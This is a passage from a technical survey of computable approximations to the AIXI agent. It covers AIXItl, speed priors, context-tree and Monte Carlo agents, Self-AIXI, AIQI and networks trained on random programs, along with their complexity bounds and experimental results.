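| 2 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^42 |

A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would take about a second to choose the first agent's action and about 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe, to choose the last agent's. Yet a 100-bit program is tiny, about as long as a dozen characters of text.

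For realistic percepts, the planning tree requires far more computation than the list of programs. With Hutter's figure of 2^16 bits for an action and its percept together, an agent that looks only one cycle ahead has 2^65,536 possible futures, or about 10^19,728.

### Hutter's chess objection

The capped agent takes about 2^l times as long as an agent that knows its environment and searches the whole planning tree. Hutter objected to the comparison rather than the factor 2^l in the same report that introduced AIXI, arguing that an agent that searches the whole tree is a poor standard.

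In chess, the result guarantees only that the capped agent does at least as well as a brute-force player that uses t steps. If each side has about 30 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead for each side means examining 900^10, or about 3 × 10^29, lines of play. With a reasonable t, a brute-force player can look only a few moves ahead and plays very badly. Hutter calls the brute-force class "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view". The guarantee doesn't cover good players, who ignore most lines.

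The time limit also excludes some important environments. In a strategic game, the environment includes an opponent who may be thinking hard, and the chemistry of biomolecules is also difficult to compute. However, Hutter expects the environment to be easy to compute in many problems of classification, sequence prediction and function minimisation.

The objection has less force for pure prediction. An agent predicting the next bit of a sequence needs a horizon of only 1, so it has no deep tree to search. The comparison then covers every predictor of at most l bits that runs within t/2 steps and starts afresh in each cycle. Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* accordingly describes time-limited mixtures as suitable for sequence prediction but not for AIXI.

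### AIXItl caps the policies instead

AIXItl limits policies to at most l bits and t steps per cycle. Within these limits, a policy can use any shortcut, including a good chess player's rules of thumb. The hard part is telling which policy is best.

Levin search, an older method, also runs all programs side by side, but it can check their answers. If a program proposes factors of a number, multiplying them shows whether they are right. An agent can't check an action this way because the action's value depends on the incomputable mixture ξ.

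Hutter therefore considers policies that print a rating along with each action. A rating is valid if it never exceeds the policy's expected reward under ξ. Valid ratings are easy to produce because a program can approximate this expected reward from below. A policy can run the approximation for a while and print the result, which may be too low but is never too high. A policy with no better estimate can print 0, which is valid because rewards are never negative.

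AIXItl then works as follows, with a third limit, l_P, on the length of proofs:

1. It writes out all strings of l_P bits and checks which of them prove, in a fixed formal system, that some policy's ratings are always valid. It keeps those policies.
2. It discards every policy longer than l bits.
3. It puts a timer on the others. If a policy hasn't printed a rating and an action within t steps of a cycle, AIXItl stops it for that cycle and sets its rating to 0.
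4. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining policies on the history so far.
5. It takes the action of the policy with the highest rating, receives a percept and returns to step 4.

AIXItl includes its own past actions in each policy's input, so it can keep policies that would have acted differently up to now. One of these may be the best from here on.

Suppose four policies are candidates in some cycle:

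| Policy | Value under ξ | Rating | Proof that its ratings are valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes |
| p₂ | 0.50 | 0.45 | Yes |
| p₃ | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| p₄ | 0.20 | 0.90 | No |

AIXItl follows p₂. It never considers p₄, whose rating is too high, because a sound formal system contains no proof that p₄'s ratings are valid. It also does not follow p₁, the best of the four, because p₁ can't compute a good lower bound on its own value within the time limit.

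Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l·t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, this is about 10^9 steps, a billionth of what the truncated mixture takes for the first agent in the table of step counts. With l = 100 and the same t, it is about 10^33.

The setup is much more expensive. Checking one string takes of the order of l_P² steps, and there are 2^(l_P) strings, so the setup takes of the order of

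l_P² · 2^(l_P)

steps. A proof about a policy has to include the policy, so l_P is normally much larger than l. If l_P is 1,000, the setup takes about 10^307 steps. At 10^9 steps per cycle, AIXItl would have to run for about 10^298 cycles before its work on choosing actions equalled its work on the setup. Hutter concedes that this limits the practical significance of the bound on time per cycle. AIXItl's own program is short, though, since its length grows only with the logarithm of l·t·l_P.

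### What the optimality theorem covers

Hutter's theorem applies to any policy p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of valid ratings within the limit l_P. After every history, AIXItl acts on a rating at least as high as p's, because p is one of the policies from which AIXItl picks the highest rating. Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p in this sense.

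The theorem is about ratings, and AIXItl may collect less reward than the rating it acted on. Suppose it follows p₂ because p₂ has a rating of 0.45. In the next cycle, p₂ may fail to find a good bound within t steps and print 0.05. AIXItl then switches to a policy with a rating of 0.1, even if staying with p₂ would have earned far more.

A related problem that Hutter discusses is that a policy may steer towards situations that only it can handle, and another policy then has to take over its half-finished plan. Because a chess player is easier to replace between games than during one, he expects little trouble in environments made up of loosely connected episodes.

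The theorem also excludes good policies that can't justify their actions with high ratings, such as p₁. Hutter doubts that sophisticated policies produce good actions without any justification, but he accepts that they may be unable to turn that justification into a bound on expected reward. The theorem likewise excludes policies whose ratings are valid but have no proof of validity, or only a proof longer than l_P.

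In his conference paper, Hutter wrote that AIXItl's behaviour converges to AIXI's as l, t and l_P go to infinity. In the longer account, he only expects it to converge "in some sense". This caution is sensible because an agent that relies on ever better estimates may keep switching forever between two equally good actions.

### What the running time depends on

| Quantity | Truncated mixture, per action | AIXItl, per cycle |
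|---|---|---|
| History length k | No factor of its own, but t must allow time to process the history | No factor, because policies keep notes |
| Horizon h | Exponential | No factor |
| Numbers of actions and percepts | Their product to the power h | No factor |
| Program-length limit l | 2^l | 2^l |
| Time limit t | Proportional | Proportional |
| Proof-length limit l_P | None | None after the setup |

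The truncated mixture evaluates each environment's probabilities for the entire history. A program limited to 1,000 steps can't read a history of 2,000 symbols, so the time limit t has to grow with the cycle number k for the agent to use the whole history. AIXItl's policies avoid the need for a growing limit by storing information between cycles.

The horizon can make the truncated mixture's running time depend on the agent's age. With a fixed lifetime of 10 cycles, two actions and four percepts, the agent has about a billion futures to consider in the first cycle and only eight in the last. Hutter discusses a discount under which the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age k, and compares this to how people of age k rarely plan more than about k years ahead. If the horizon equals k, the agent considers 8^10 futures in cycle 10 and 8^20 in cycle 20, so a decision in cycle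 20 takes about a billion times as much computation as one in cycle 10.

In AIXItl, a longer horizon affects the quality of decisions rather than the time they take. With t = 1,000, a policy has time to visit the 512 futures three cycles ahead, but not the 4,096 futures four cycles ahead. If the horizon is 10, it has to plan without visiting every future, or it will receive a low rating.

Likewise, neither agent takes longer to act when its environment takes longer to compute. If the true environment needs a million steps per percept and t is 1,000, the truncated mixture excludes it, and the agent predicts with the best-fitting environments that run within the limit. Including the true environment requires raising t a thousandfold, which increases the agent's running time by the same factor.

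### Complexity as a cost in data and as a cost in computing

An environment can be complex because its shortest program is long or because that program takes a long time to run. The program's length, K(μ), determines how much data a universal predictor may need, since Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is about 0.35·K(μ). Leike and Hutter quote a similar result for wrong guesses. If a predictor that knows μ makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E + O(√E). Neither bound depends on how long μ's program takes to run.

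An environment might have a 100-bit program that computes for 10^30 steps before each percept. The bound on the squared error is about 35, so AIXI would learn to predict this environment quickly, but a real computer couldn't work out the predictions. Another environment might read its percepts from a patternless table of a billion bits. Anyone who has the table can predict the next percept at once, but the bound on the squared error is about 350 million, and an agent may need a very long time to learn the table.

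For agents that try all programs up to a certain length, each extra bit in the environment's description doubles the computing time and raises the bound on prediction error by a fixed amount. A slow environment increases only the computing time, in proportion to the time limit t. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that predicting the effects of actions can require extensive computation even in an environment with a short description.

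Hutter illustrates the difference with RSA, an encryption method whose public key n is the product of two large primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with n, but decrypting it requires the primes. The decryption rule is to factor n and then apply a simple formula, which is short enough that AIXI needs very little data to learn it. A real agent that learned the same rule would still have to factor n, which ordinary methods can't do in a reasonable time if n is large enough.

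If someone tells the agent the two primes in the first cycle, it learns almost nothing in terms of description length, because a short program could have derived them from n, but it avoids nearly all the computation. Hutter considers this separation of data efficiency from computing efficiency a key insight behind his theory.

### Planning in a known environment

Even an agent that knows its environment has to plan, and how hard planning is depends on what the agent can observe. The easiest case is a Markov decision problem, in which the agent always sees the environment's current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on this state and the agent's action.

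The agent can then avoid searching most of the planning tree, because different histories lead to the same states. With 100 states, two actions and a horizon of 10, the full tree has (2 × 100)^10 futures, or about 10^23. Dynamic programming instead computes the best value of each state with one cycle left, then two, and so on. This takes about 10 × 100 × 2 × 100 = 200,000 operations.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that a program can find an optimal policy in polynomial time for finite horizons, infinite horizons with discounting, and long-run averages. These problems are also P-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest that a program can solve in polynomial time. Many processors working in parallel therefore probably can't solve them very quickly, although they can if the environment is deterministic.

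*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that these results assume the problem's description lists every state. A machine with 100 switches has 2^100 states, but a few lines can describe it. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* proves that the optimal policy can't be computed in polynomial time if the description is short enough compared with the number of states. The environments in AIXI's mixture are programs, which are such short descriptions.

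Treating each complete history as a state turns AIXI's planning into a Markov decision problem. As Hutter notes, each such state occurs at most once in the agent's life, so dynamic programming has no repeated states to merge. A running time polynomial in the number of states would still be exponential in the horizon.

Planning becomes harder if the agent sees only part of the state, as in a card game. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove that it is then PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold, when the horizon is no longer than the description of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A search of the planning tree needs only polynomial memory, since it can follow one branch at a time and remember only where it is, but it may have to visit exponentially many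 branches.

A planner that ran in polynomial time on all these problems would also solve every other problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. So a better algorithm probably cannot reduce the exponential dependence on h to a polynomial one in general. Particular environments may still allow faster planning, as the Markov case does.

For an infinite horizon, the question about the threshold is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, derive this from a known result about machines that move randomly between finitely many states as they read a string. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with probability above a given threshold. If we treat the symbols as actions, finding such a string becomes a planning problem for an agent that observes nothing.

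The result holds with or without discounting. With discounting, a program can find a policy within ε of the best, as Leike and Hutter showed, but it may never determine whether the best value is exactly 0.5 or slightly above it. The extended version of the work, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003), therefore claims that approximation is undecidable only for goals without discounting.

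| What the agent sees | Horizon | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state, from an explicit list | Finite or infinite | Find an optimal policy | P-complete |
| Part of the state | Finite, no longer than the description | Decide whether a policy beats a threshold | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Infinite | Decide whether a policy beats a threshold | Undecidable |
| Part of the state | Infinite, with a computable discount | Find a policy within ε of the best | Computable |

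### Katayama's agents without caps

Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, removes Hutter's length limit and timeout but keeps the agent computable by writing the environments in a language whose programs always halt. Typed lambda calculi, which are small formal languages for defining functions, have this property, and so does the programming language Agda.

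The mixture then contains infinitely many environments, but each eventually produces an output, so a program can compute the value of every action to any precision. Katayama's method computes these values digit by digit without revising any. Ordinary binary notation doesn't allow this, because a carry from a much later digit can change the first one. The method instead uses the digits −1, 0 and 1, so later digits can raise or lower the value without changing earlier ones.

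To avoid exact ties, Katayama reduces each environment's weight by a tiny random amount, for example up to one part in 2^64. The values of two actions are then equal with probability 0, unless the agent knows beforehand that they must be equal. The agent can therefore compute its exact choice in every cycle with probability 1.

This doesn't contradict the proof that AIXI is incomputable, because any language whose programs always halt leaves out some computable environments. Katayama's mixture must omit, for example, the environment that always rewards the opposite of what his agent does. He considers the loss acceptable. An environment in his language can still simulate any Turing machine over many cycles, by carrying out one step per cycle and storing the tape in between, but it can't run an arbitrary computation to the end within a single cycle.

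Katayama argues that his agents are more powerful than AIXItl because their language can express every Turing machine with a timeout. AIXItl's limits apply to policies, and its valid ratings refer to the full mixture ξ. Katayama's comparison instead treats the limits as applying to environments, as they do in the truncated mixture. It shows that his agents consider a larger class of environments than the truncated mixture does, but not that they outperform AIXItl.

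Removing the timeout also removes the bound on running time, because a program that is certain to halt can still run for an enormous number of steps. The agent can sometimes skip such programs. If left leads right by 0.03 and the environments it hasn't run could together shift the difference by at most 0.01, it can go left without running them. Katayama acknowledges that the time saved is unpredictable and depends on the history. When only the random changes to the weights separate two actions, the gap may be as small as 2^(−64), and the agent may have to run every program of up to about 64 bits. If there is a deadline, Katayama's agent chooses at random among the actions that look best at the precision it has reached.

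### Hutter's fastest algorithm

The factor 2^l arises because AIXItl spends as much time on useless policies as on good ones. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids a factor of this kind for problems that have a formal specification. Let p be any program that provably solves such a problem, with a provable bound t_p(x) on its running time for input x. Hutter's algorithm solves the problem in time at most

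5·t_p(x) + d_p·time(t_p(x)) + c_p,

where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to compute the bound itself. The constants c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody needs to know p in advance.

The algorithm divides its time among three tasks:

- It spends 10 per cent on searching through all proofs for programs that solve the problem within a stated time bound.
- It spends 10 per cent on computing these time bounds for the given input x.
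- It spends 80 per cent on running the program with the lowest bound found so far, first for one step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

The factor of 5 comes from the third task. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so all the runs together take at most about four times t_p(x). The third task gets 80 per cent of the computing time, and dividing four by 80 per cent gives five.

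For example, the usual method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. If some program provably takes only d·n²·log n steps, where d is a constant, Hutter's algorithm takes about five times as long as that program on large matrices, even if nobody has discovered the program.

The constants d_p and c_p are very large. Hutter gives d_p as 40 × 2^n, where n is the combined length in bits of the program and its time bound. If n is 100, d_p is about 5 × 10^31. If the shortest proof has 1,000 bits, c_p is around 10^309. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) summarises the running time as O(t_p), which hides both constants. Hutter warns against this notation, under which 10^42 counts as O(1). The truncated mixture needs about that many steps for a single action when l is 100.

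If the algorithm solves the same problem for many inputs, it can save its progress through the proofs and spend the time c_p only once. It also works for a continuing stream of inputs and outputs, such as an agent's percepts and actions. Hutter therefore presents it as a way to avoid AIXItl's factor of 2^l, though it adds an even larger constant to the running time.

One could apply the algorithm to AIXItl to search for the fastest program that provably takes the same actions. This would remove the factor 2^l only if such a program exists and is much faster than running all the policies, which the theorem doesn't show. For AIXI itself, the theorem gives no bound, because no program p computes it.

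## What working approximations keep and what they give up

Three parts of AIXI make it hard or impossible to compute: a class that contains every lower semicomputable environment, a weighting that doesn't depend on how long programs run, and a planning tree that grows exponentially with the horizon. AIXItl keeps the full mixture as its standard, which requires an enormous search through proofs. Other systems replace one or more of these parts with something easier to compute, and some run on ordinary computers.

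The newest approximations drop the planning tree. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define an agent called AIQI that predicts how much reward will follow each action instead of modelling its environment. They prove that an idealised version eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible value. The version they ran plays rock-paper-scissors, a three-card poker game and a 4 × 4 grid puzzle, all of which an AIXI approximation had already played in 2011. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) deals only with prediction, and works out how badly a predictor can fail if it is almost as good as Solomonoff's.

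Calling such a system an "approximation" of AIXI can mean two things. The system might come arbitrarily close to AIXI given enough time, memory and experience, or it might approach the best agent for some smaller class of environments and get no closer to AIXI than that.

### Speed priors: a different weighting

The Solomonoff prior M gives a program the same weight no matter how long it takes to print its output. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which penalises slow programs. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* presents it as a way to scale AIXI's approach down to something computable. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general results about how well such priors predict and how long they take to compute.

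They also introduced a variant with a simple formula:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling a program's running time costs it as much weight as adding one bit to its length. All strings that take more than a million steps to compute share at most a millionth of the total probability. The 10-bit program that counts to 10^(10^100) before paying a reward, which could reverse AIXI's choice, has practically no effect under this prior.

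Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, comes from a procedure that runs programs in phases. In phase i, each program p of at most i bits runs for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor, this gives each program a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x), which penalises length twice. The priors can therefore disagree about which explanation of the data is best:

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
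|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and slow | 10 | 2^20 | 2^(−10) | 2^(−30) | 2^(−40) |
| Long and fast | 20 | 2^5 | 2^(−20) | 2^(−25) | 2^(−45) |

M and S_Fast favour the short program, but S_Kt favours the fast one.

S_Kt predicts well if a program can compute the source's probabilities in polynomial time, at least up to a constant factor. Let L be the expected loss, over n symbols, of a predictor that knows the source. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor using S_Kt loses at most

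2D + 2√(L·D)

more, where D grows no faster than log n. If the source always produces the same sequence, L can be 0, and the number of wrong guesses grows at most logarithmically. With M it would stay below a fixed number.

The logarithm comes from the penalty for time. A program that takes n² steps to print n symbols loses about 40 bits of weight over a million symbols. A program that takes 2^n steps loses a bit with every symbol, which makes the error bound useless.

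For S_Fast, Filan and colleagues prove a similar bound only for sequences without randomness. When the source is random, such as a coin, the double penalty on length can grow in proportion to n. They suspect that no such bound holds for S_Fast in general.

The time needed to compute either prior to within a given percentage depends on the history, here a string of n bits:

| String | S_Fast | S_Kt |
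|---|---|---|
| Any string | At most exponential in n | At most doubly exponential in n |
| Beginning of a sequence that a program computes in polynomial time | Polynomial | At most exponential |

To compute S_Fast, a program runs the phases in order and stops when the remaining ones can add too little to matter. All phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k). The first k phases take 2^(k+1)·(k − 1) + 2 steps, or about 40 million for k = 20. Since a string of n bits can have a prior of around 2^(−2n), the program may need about 2n phases. Each extra bit of history then multiplies the time by roughly four. For S_Kt, the bound on the remaining weight shrinks only like 2/(k + 1), so the number of phases may have to grow exponentially with n.

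Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. If one were, the adversarial sequence against it, built like the one against M, would also be computable in polynomial time. The predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on such a sequence, but this one is built to cause more.

An older method by Vovk runs in polynomial time, but the user has to choose the polynomial in advance, and the method has no guarantee for sources that take longer. S_Kt covers every polynomial at once but is slower to compute.

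### Context trees: a smaller class of environments

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) replaced both AIXI's class of environments and its planning method. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, predicts with context tree weighting, a data-compression algorithm that predicts each bit from the bits just before it.

A context tree specifies how many of the preceding bits matter. In one tree, for example, the chance of a 1 is 0.1 if the last bit was a 1. If the last bit was a 0, the tree looks one bit further back, and the chance is 0.3 after 10 and 0.5 after 00. The agent learns these probabilities by counting. If it has seen a zeros and b ones in some context, it gives another 1 a probability of

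(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

After three ones and no zeros, this is 0.875.

The right tree is unknown, so the agent mixes all trees up to some depth D. There are 458,330 trees of depth at most 5, and more than 2^(2^95) of depth at most 96, the depth Veness and colleagues used in several tests. Context tree weighting computes the exact mixture in time proportional to D for each bit, without evaluating the trees one by one.

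It does this by storing one number P for each context. A tree can either stop at that context and use its counts, or look one bit further back. Each option gets half the weight:

P(context) = ½ · (probability from the counts) + ½ · P(context preceded by 0) · P(context preceded by 1).

The product covers every combination of a tree for one longer context with a tree for the other, so the algorithm doesn't have to list them. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest history, which number 97 when D = 96.

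Smaller trees get more weight, much as shorter programs do in AIXI. If D is 3, the example tree's code is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. The agent includes actions in the context but doesn't try to predict them.

The approximation keeps only a short memory. In the Pac-Man test, an action, an observation and a reward together take up 26 bits, so the agent's 96 bits of memory cover less than four cycles, and it can't use information about a wall it saw ten moves ago.

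Some simple rules are impractical for a context tree to learn, even when they depend only on bits within the tree's depth. Suppose the agent sees 20 random bits and must then report whether the number of 1s was even. A short program computes this, so AIXI would learn the rule quickly. A context tree needs a separate branch for each of the 1,048,576 possible strings, and the agent must learn the answer for each one from experience. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

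### Monte Carlo tree search: cheaper planning

MC-AIXI-CTW plans by simulating a limited number of possible futures. In each simulation, it chooses actions for itself and draws percepts from the context-tree mixture. At a point that earlier simulations have already explored, it picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C·√(log T / Tₐ),

where the average is on a scale from 0 to 1, T is the number of earlier visits to this point, Tₐ is the number of times it tried action a there, and C sets how much it explores. Suppose C = 1 and the agent has tried left 90 times with an average of 0.6 and right 10 times with an average of 0.5. Left scores about 0.83 and right about 1.18, so the next simulation tries right.

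When a simulation reaches a new point, the agent plays random actions until the horizon and then updates the averages along the path. The search can stop at any time and return the action with the best average. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values a full planning tree would give under the same model.

The time per simulation is proportional to the horizon, the depth of the context tree and the number of bits in a percept. In Pac-Man, with a horizon of 4, the full planning tree has up to 2^104 futures, or about 2 × 10^31. The agent instead ran 500 simulations per action, which took around 4.6 million updates to stored contexts.

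Veness and colleagues count constant time per cycle among the advantages of their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW. This is accurate as long as the depth, horizon and number of simulations stay fixed, because the work per cycle then doesn't grow with the history. The agent's memory use can still grow, at most in proportion to the number of cycles.

The guarantee covers environments in which the next percept depends only on the last n cycles, under a fixed rule. If the trees are deep enough, the average squared error in the agent's estimate of a policy's value shrinks to 0, roughly as (log b)/b over b cycles. If the agent can also recover from every mistake, its long-run average reward should approach the best possible. Veness and colleagues concede that their argument for this last result isn't completely rigorous.

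AIXI explores when the information it would gain is worth having over its long planning horizon. MC-AIXI-CTW can't plan far enough ahead to account for most of this benefit, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions, often at first and less often over time.

### The experiments of 2011

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems. They let it learn while exploring, then switched off exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists what the agent needed on an eight-core workstation of the time to reach optimal or nearly optimal play in eight of the problems.

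| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
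| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one door hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after listening once has an expected reward of −6.5, but after two reports that agree it is about 6.7, so the agent has to learn to give up some reward for information. In Extended Tiger, the agent can listen only while sitting and must stand up to open a door.

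Extended Tiger also shows what the tree search contributes. Veness and colleagues replaced it with a simpler method that tries each first action and then plays at random. With the same number of simulations, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On most of the other problems, the simpler method did almost as well. They attribute this to learning a good model being more important on those problems than planning several steps ahead.

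Kuhn poker has only three cards, yet the agent needed five million cycles to reach an average reward of 1/18 per round, the best possible against a perfect opponent. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems.

The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent didn't know the maze and sensed only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and a faint smell of food. It lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gained 10 for each piece of food and 100 for clearing the maze. Veness and colleagues trained it for 250,000 cycles and then tested it with 500 to 5,000 simulations per action. Its rewards rose with more training and more simulations, but nobody knows the optimal score. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to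 chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, the agent introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023), keeps AIXI's mixture of environments but does not search for the best future actions. Instead, it predicts its own behaviour with a second mixture, over policies. In each cycle, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will then act as this second mixture predicts.

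Evaluating one way of acting is easier than finding the best one. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average over 10,000 simulated futures is usually within 0.01 of the true value. A longer horizon makes each simulation take longer but doesn't require more simulations.

Self-AIXI may underestimate itself. Suppose an agent knows that going right gives a reward of 0.6, and that going left leads to a room with two buttons, one giving 1 and the other 0. AIXI goes left, since it plans to press the better button. Self-AIXI may at first assign a probability of 1/2 to pressing each button. Left then seems worth only 0.5, so it goes right, although it would press the better button if it ever entered the room. It might correct this estimate by watching itself make similar choices elsewhere, but it might also go right forever.

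Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to 0, under an assumption that excludes such traps. They call this assumption "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that it holds except in exotic cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also points out that Self-AIXI must explore enough to collect the right data.

Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making the agent act at random with a small probability. The agent then sometimes enters the room, sees itself press the better button and improves its forecast. They prove that this version eventually stays within ε of the best possible value, where ε depends on how often the agent explores.

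The proof still requires the mixture of policies to include the policy that Self-AIXI follows, and Meulemans and colleagues stress that convergence depends on this. The requirement is hard to meet because the agent's policy depends on the mixture. Wyeth and colleagues apply their reflective oracle to this problem too.

Catt and colleagues classify Self-AIXI as impractical. They also tested a computable version that uses context trees. It beat a comparable AIXI approximation in three of five environments and matched it in the other two.

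AIQI also drops the model of the environment. It keeps a mixture of predictors that estimate its future reward from the history and the next action. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for occasional random actions.

The agent can't observe its reward over the next H cycles until those cycles have passed. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H. Each predictor makes a forecast only every N cycles, so the outcome of its last forecast is always available by the time it makes the next one.

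Kim and Lee give settings that guarantee a loss of at most ε in the long run. For ε = 0.1 and a discount that falls by 10 per cent per cycle, an agent can meet this bound by looking 66 cycles ahead, using 104 predictors, rounding total rewards to 1,000 levels and acting at random once in 1,000 cycles. AIXI has no such guarantee, because Tor Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no policy without randomness can ensure a long-run loss below 1/4 in every computable environment.

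AIQI's proof has a condition similar to Self-AIXI's, that the predictors must include the true distribution of the rewards AIQI's own behaviour produces. AIQI also learns less than AIXI from watching others. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the agent chooses action 1 in every cycle of an episode, and a small guaranteed reward if it starts with any other action. The agent's data come from a player who often starts with action 1 but usually chooses a different action later in the episode. AIQI learns that starting with action 1 rarely earns the reward, and avoids it. AIXI would learn the rules of the task and could disregard the other player's mistakes.

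Kim and Lee compared a context-tree version of AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the problems from 2011. Given the same limited computing time, AIQI did better on all three because it doesn't simulate futures. But it learned from 100,000 cycles, while MC-AIXI-CTW had only 10,000. MC-AIXI-CTW can also reach optimal play if given far more computation. The result therefore favours AIQI when experience is plentiful but computing time is limited.

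### Neural networks trained on random programs

Running random programs on a universal machine gives samples from the Solomonoff prior M, but some programs run forever. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) therefore stops each program after s steps and limits programs to L bits and outputs to n symbols. The resulting prior is computable and rises towards M as the three limits grow. A neural network that learned to predict these samples perfectly would make the same predictions as this limited prior.

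In the experiments, random programs ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them beat a rough benchmark calculated from the programs that had produced the sequences. In a separate test on data from random context trees, the largest Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched context tree weighting, the optimal predictor for such data.

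Training on random programs also helped Transformers a little on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But the Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in Solomonoff's sense.

This approach moves most of the computation from prediction to training. A trained network does a limited amount of computation per symbol, however long the original program ran. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that reproducing s steps of computation would naively require a network with s layers, although networks can sometimes learn shortcuts. A fixed network therefore can't reproduce arbitrarily long computations.

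Even a network that comes very close to the ideal can fail badly in particular environments. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose total expected loss over the whole sequence is within η bits of the mixture's. In their example, the predictor copies the mixture except after one particular beginning, which has probability 2^(−20) under the mixture. After that beginning, it guesses at random for 10,485 bits. The guessing adds at most 10,485 bits of loss but happens only about once in a million runs, so it adds at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss.

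In the environment that always produces this sequence, however, the guessing happens every time. The squared errors for both possible symbols total more than 5,000. If the environment has weight 2^(−20), the exact mixture's total is at most about 14.

The extra error can be as large as η·2^K(μ), up to a constant factor, so each additional bit of complexity doubles the possible extra error. Li and Teng prove that errors of this size occur for infinitely many environments. But the average extra error over all environments, weighted by the prior, is only of order η. This helps explain how a predictor can do very well on broad benchmarks and still fail in rare cases. If no environment has more than C times its training weight in the test, the total error is at most of order log C + C·η.

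These results are about passive prediction. Good average performance is less of a safeguard for an agent, because its own actions can lead it into rare histories.

### Which systems converge to AIXI

| System | Part it replaces | Running time | What it approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed priors | Weighting | Up to exponential (S_Fast) or doubly exponential (S_Kt) in the length of the history | Good predictions for sources that are fast to compute |
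| MC-AIXI-CTW | Class and planning | Proportional to depth, horizon, percept length and simulations | The best agent for environments with a short memory |
| Self-AIXI with exploration | Planning | None with universal mixtures | Within ε of the best possible value |
| AIQI | Environment model and planning | None with a universal class of predictors | Within ε of the best possible value |
| Networks trained on random programs | Direct computation of the prior | Limited work per symbol after training | M, if network size and training had no limits |

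More computing time gives a more exact value of a speed prior but does not turn it into M, because a speed prior has no length or time limit to raise. For a source computable in polynomial time, the average error per symbol tends to 0 under both S_Kt and M, but for slower sources the speed prior may never learn what M learns.

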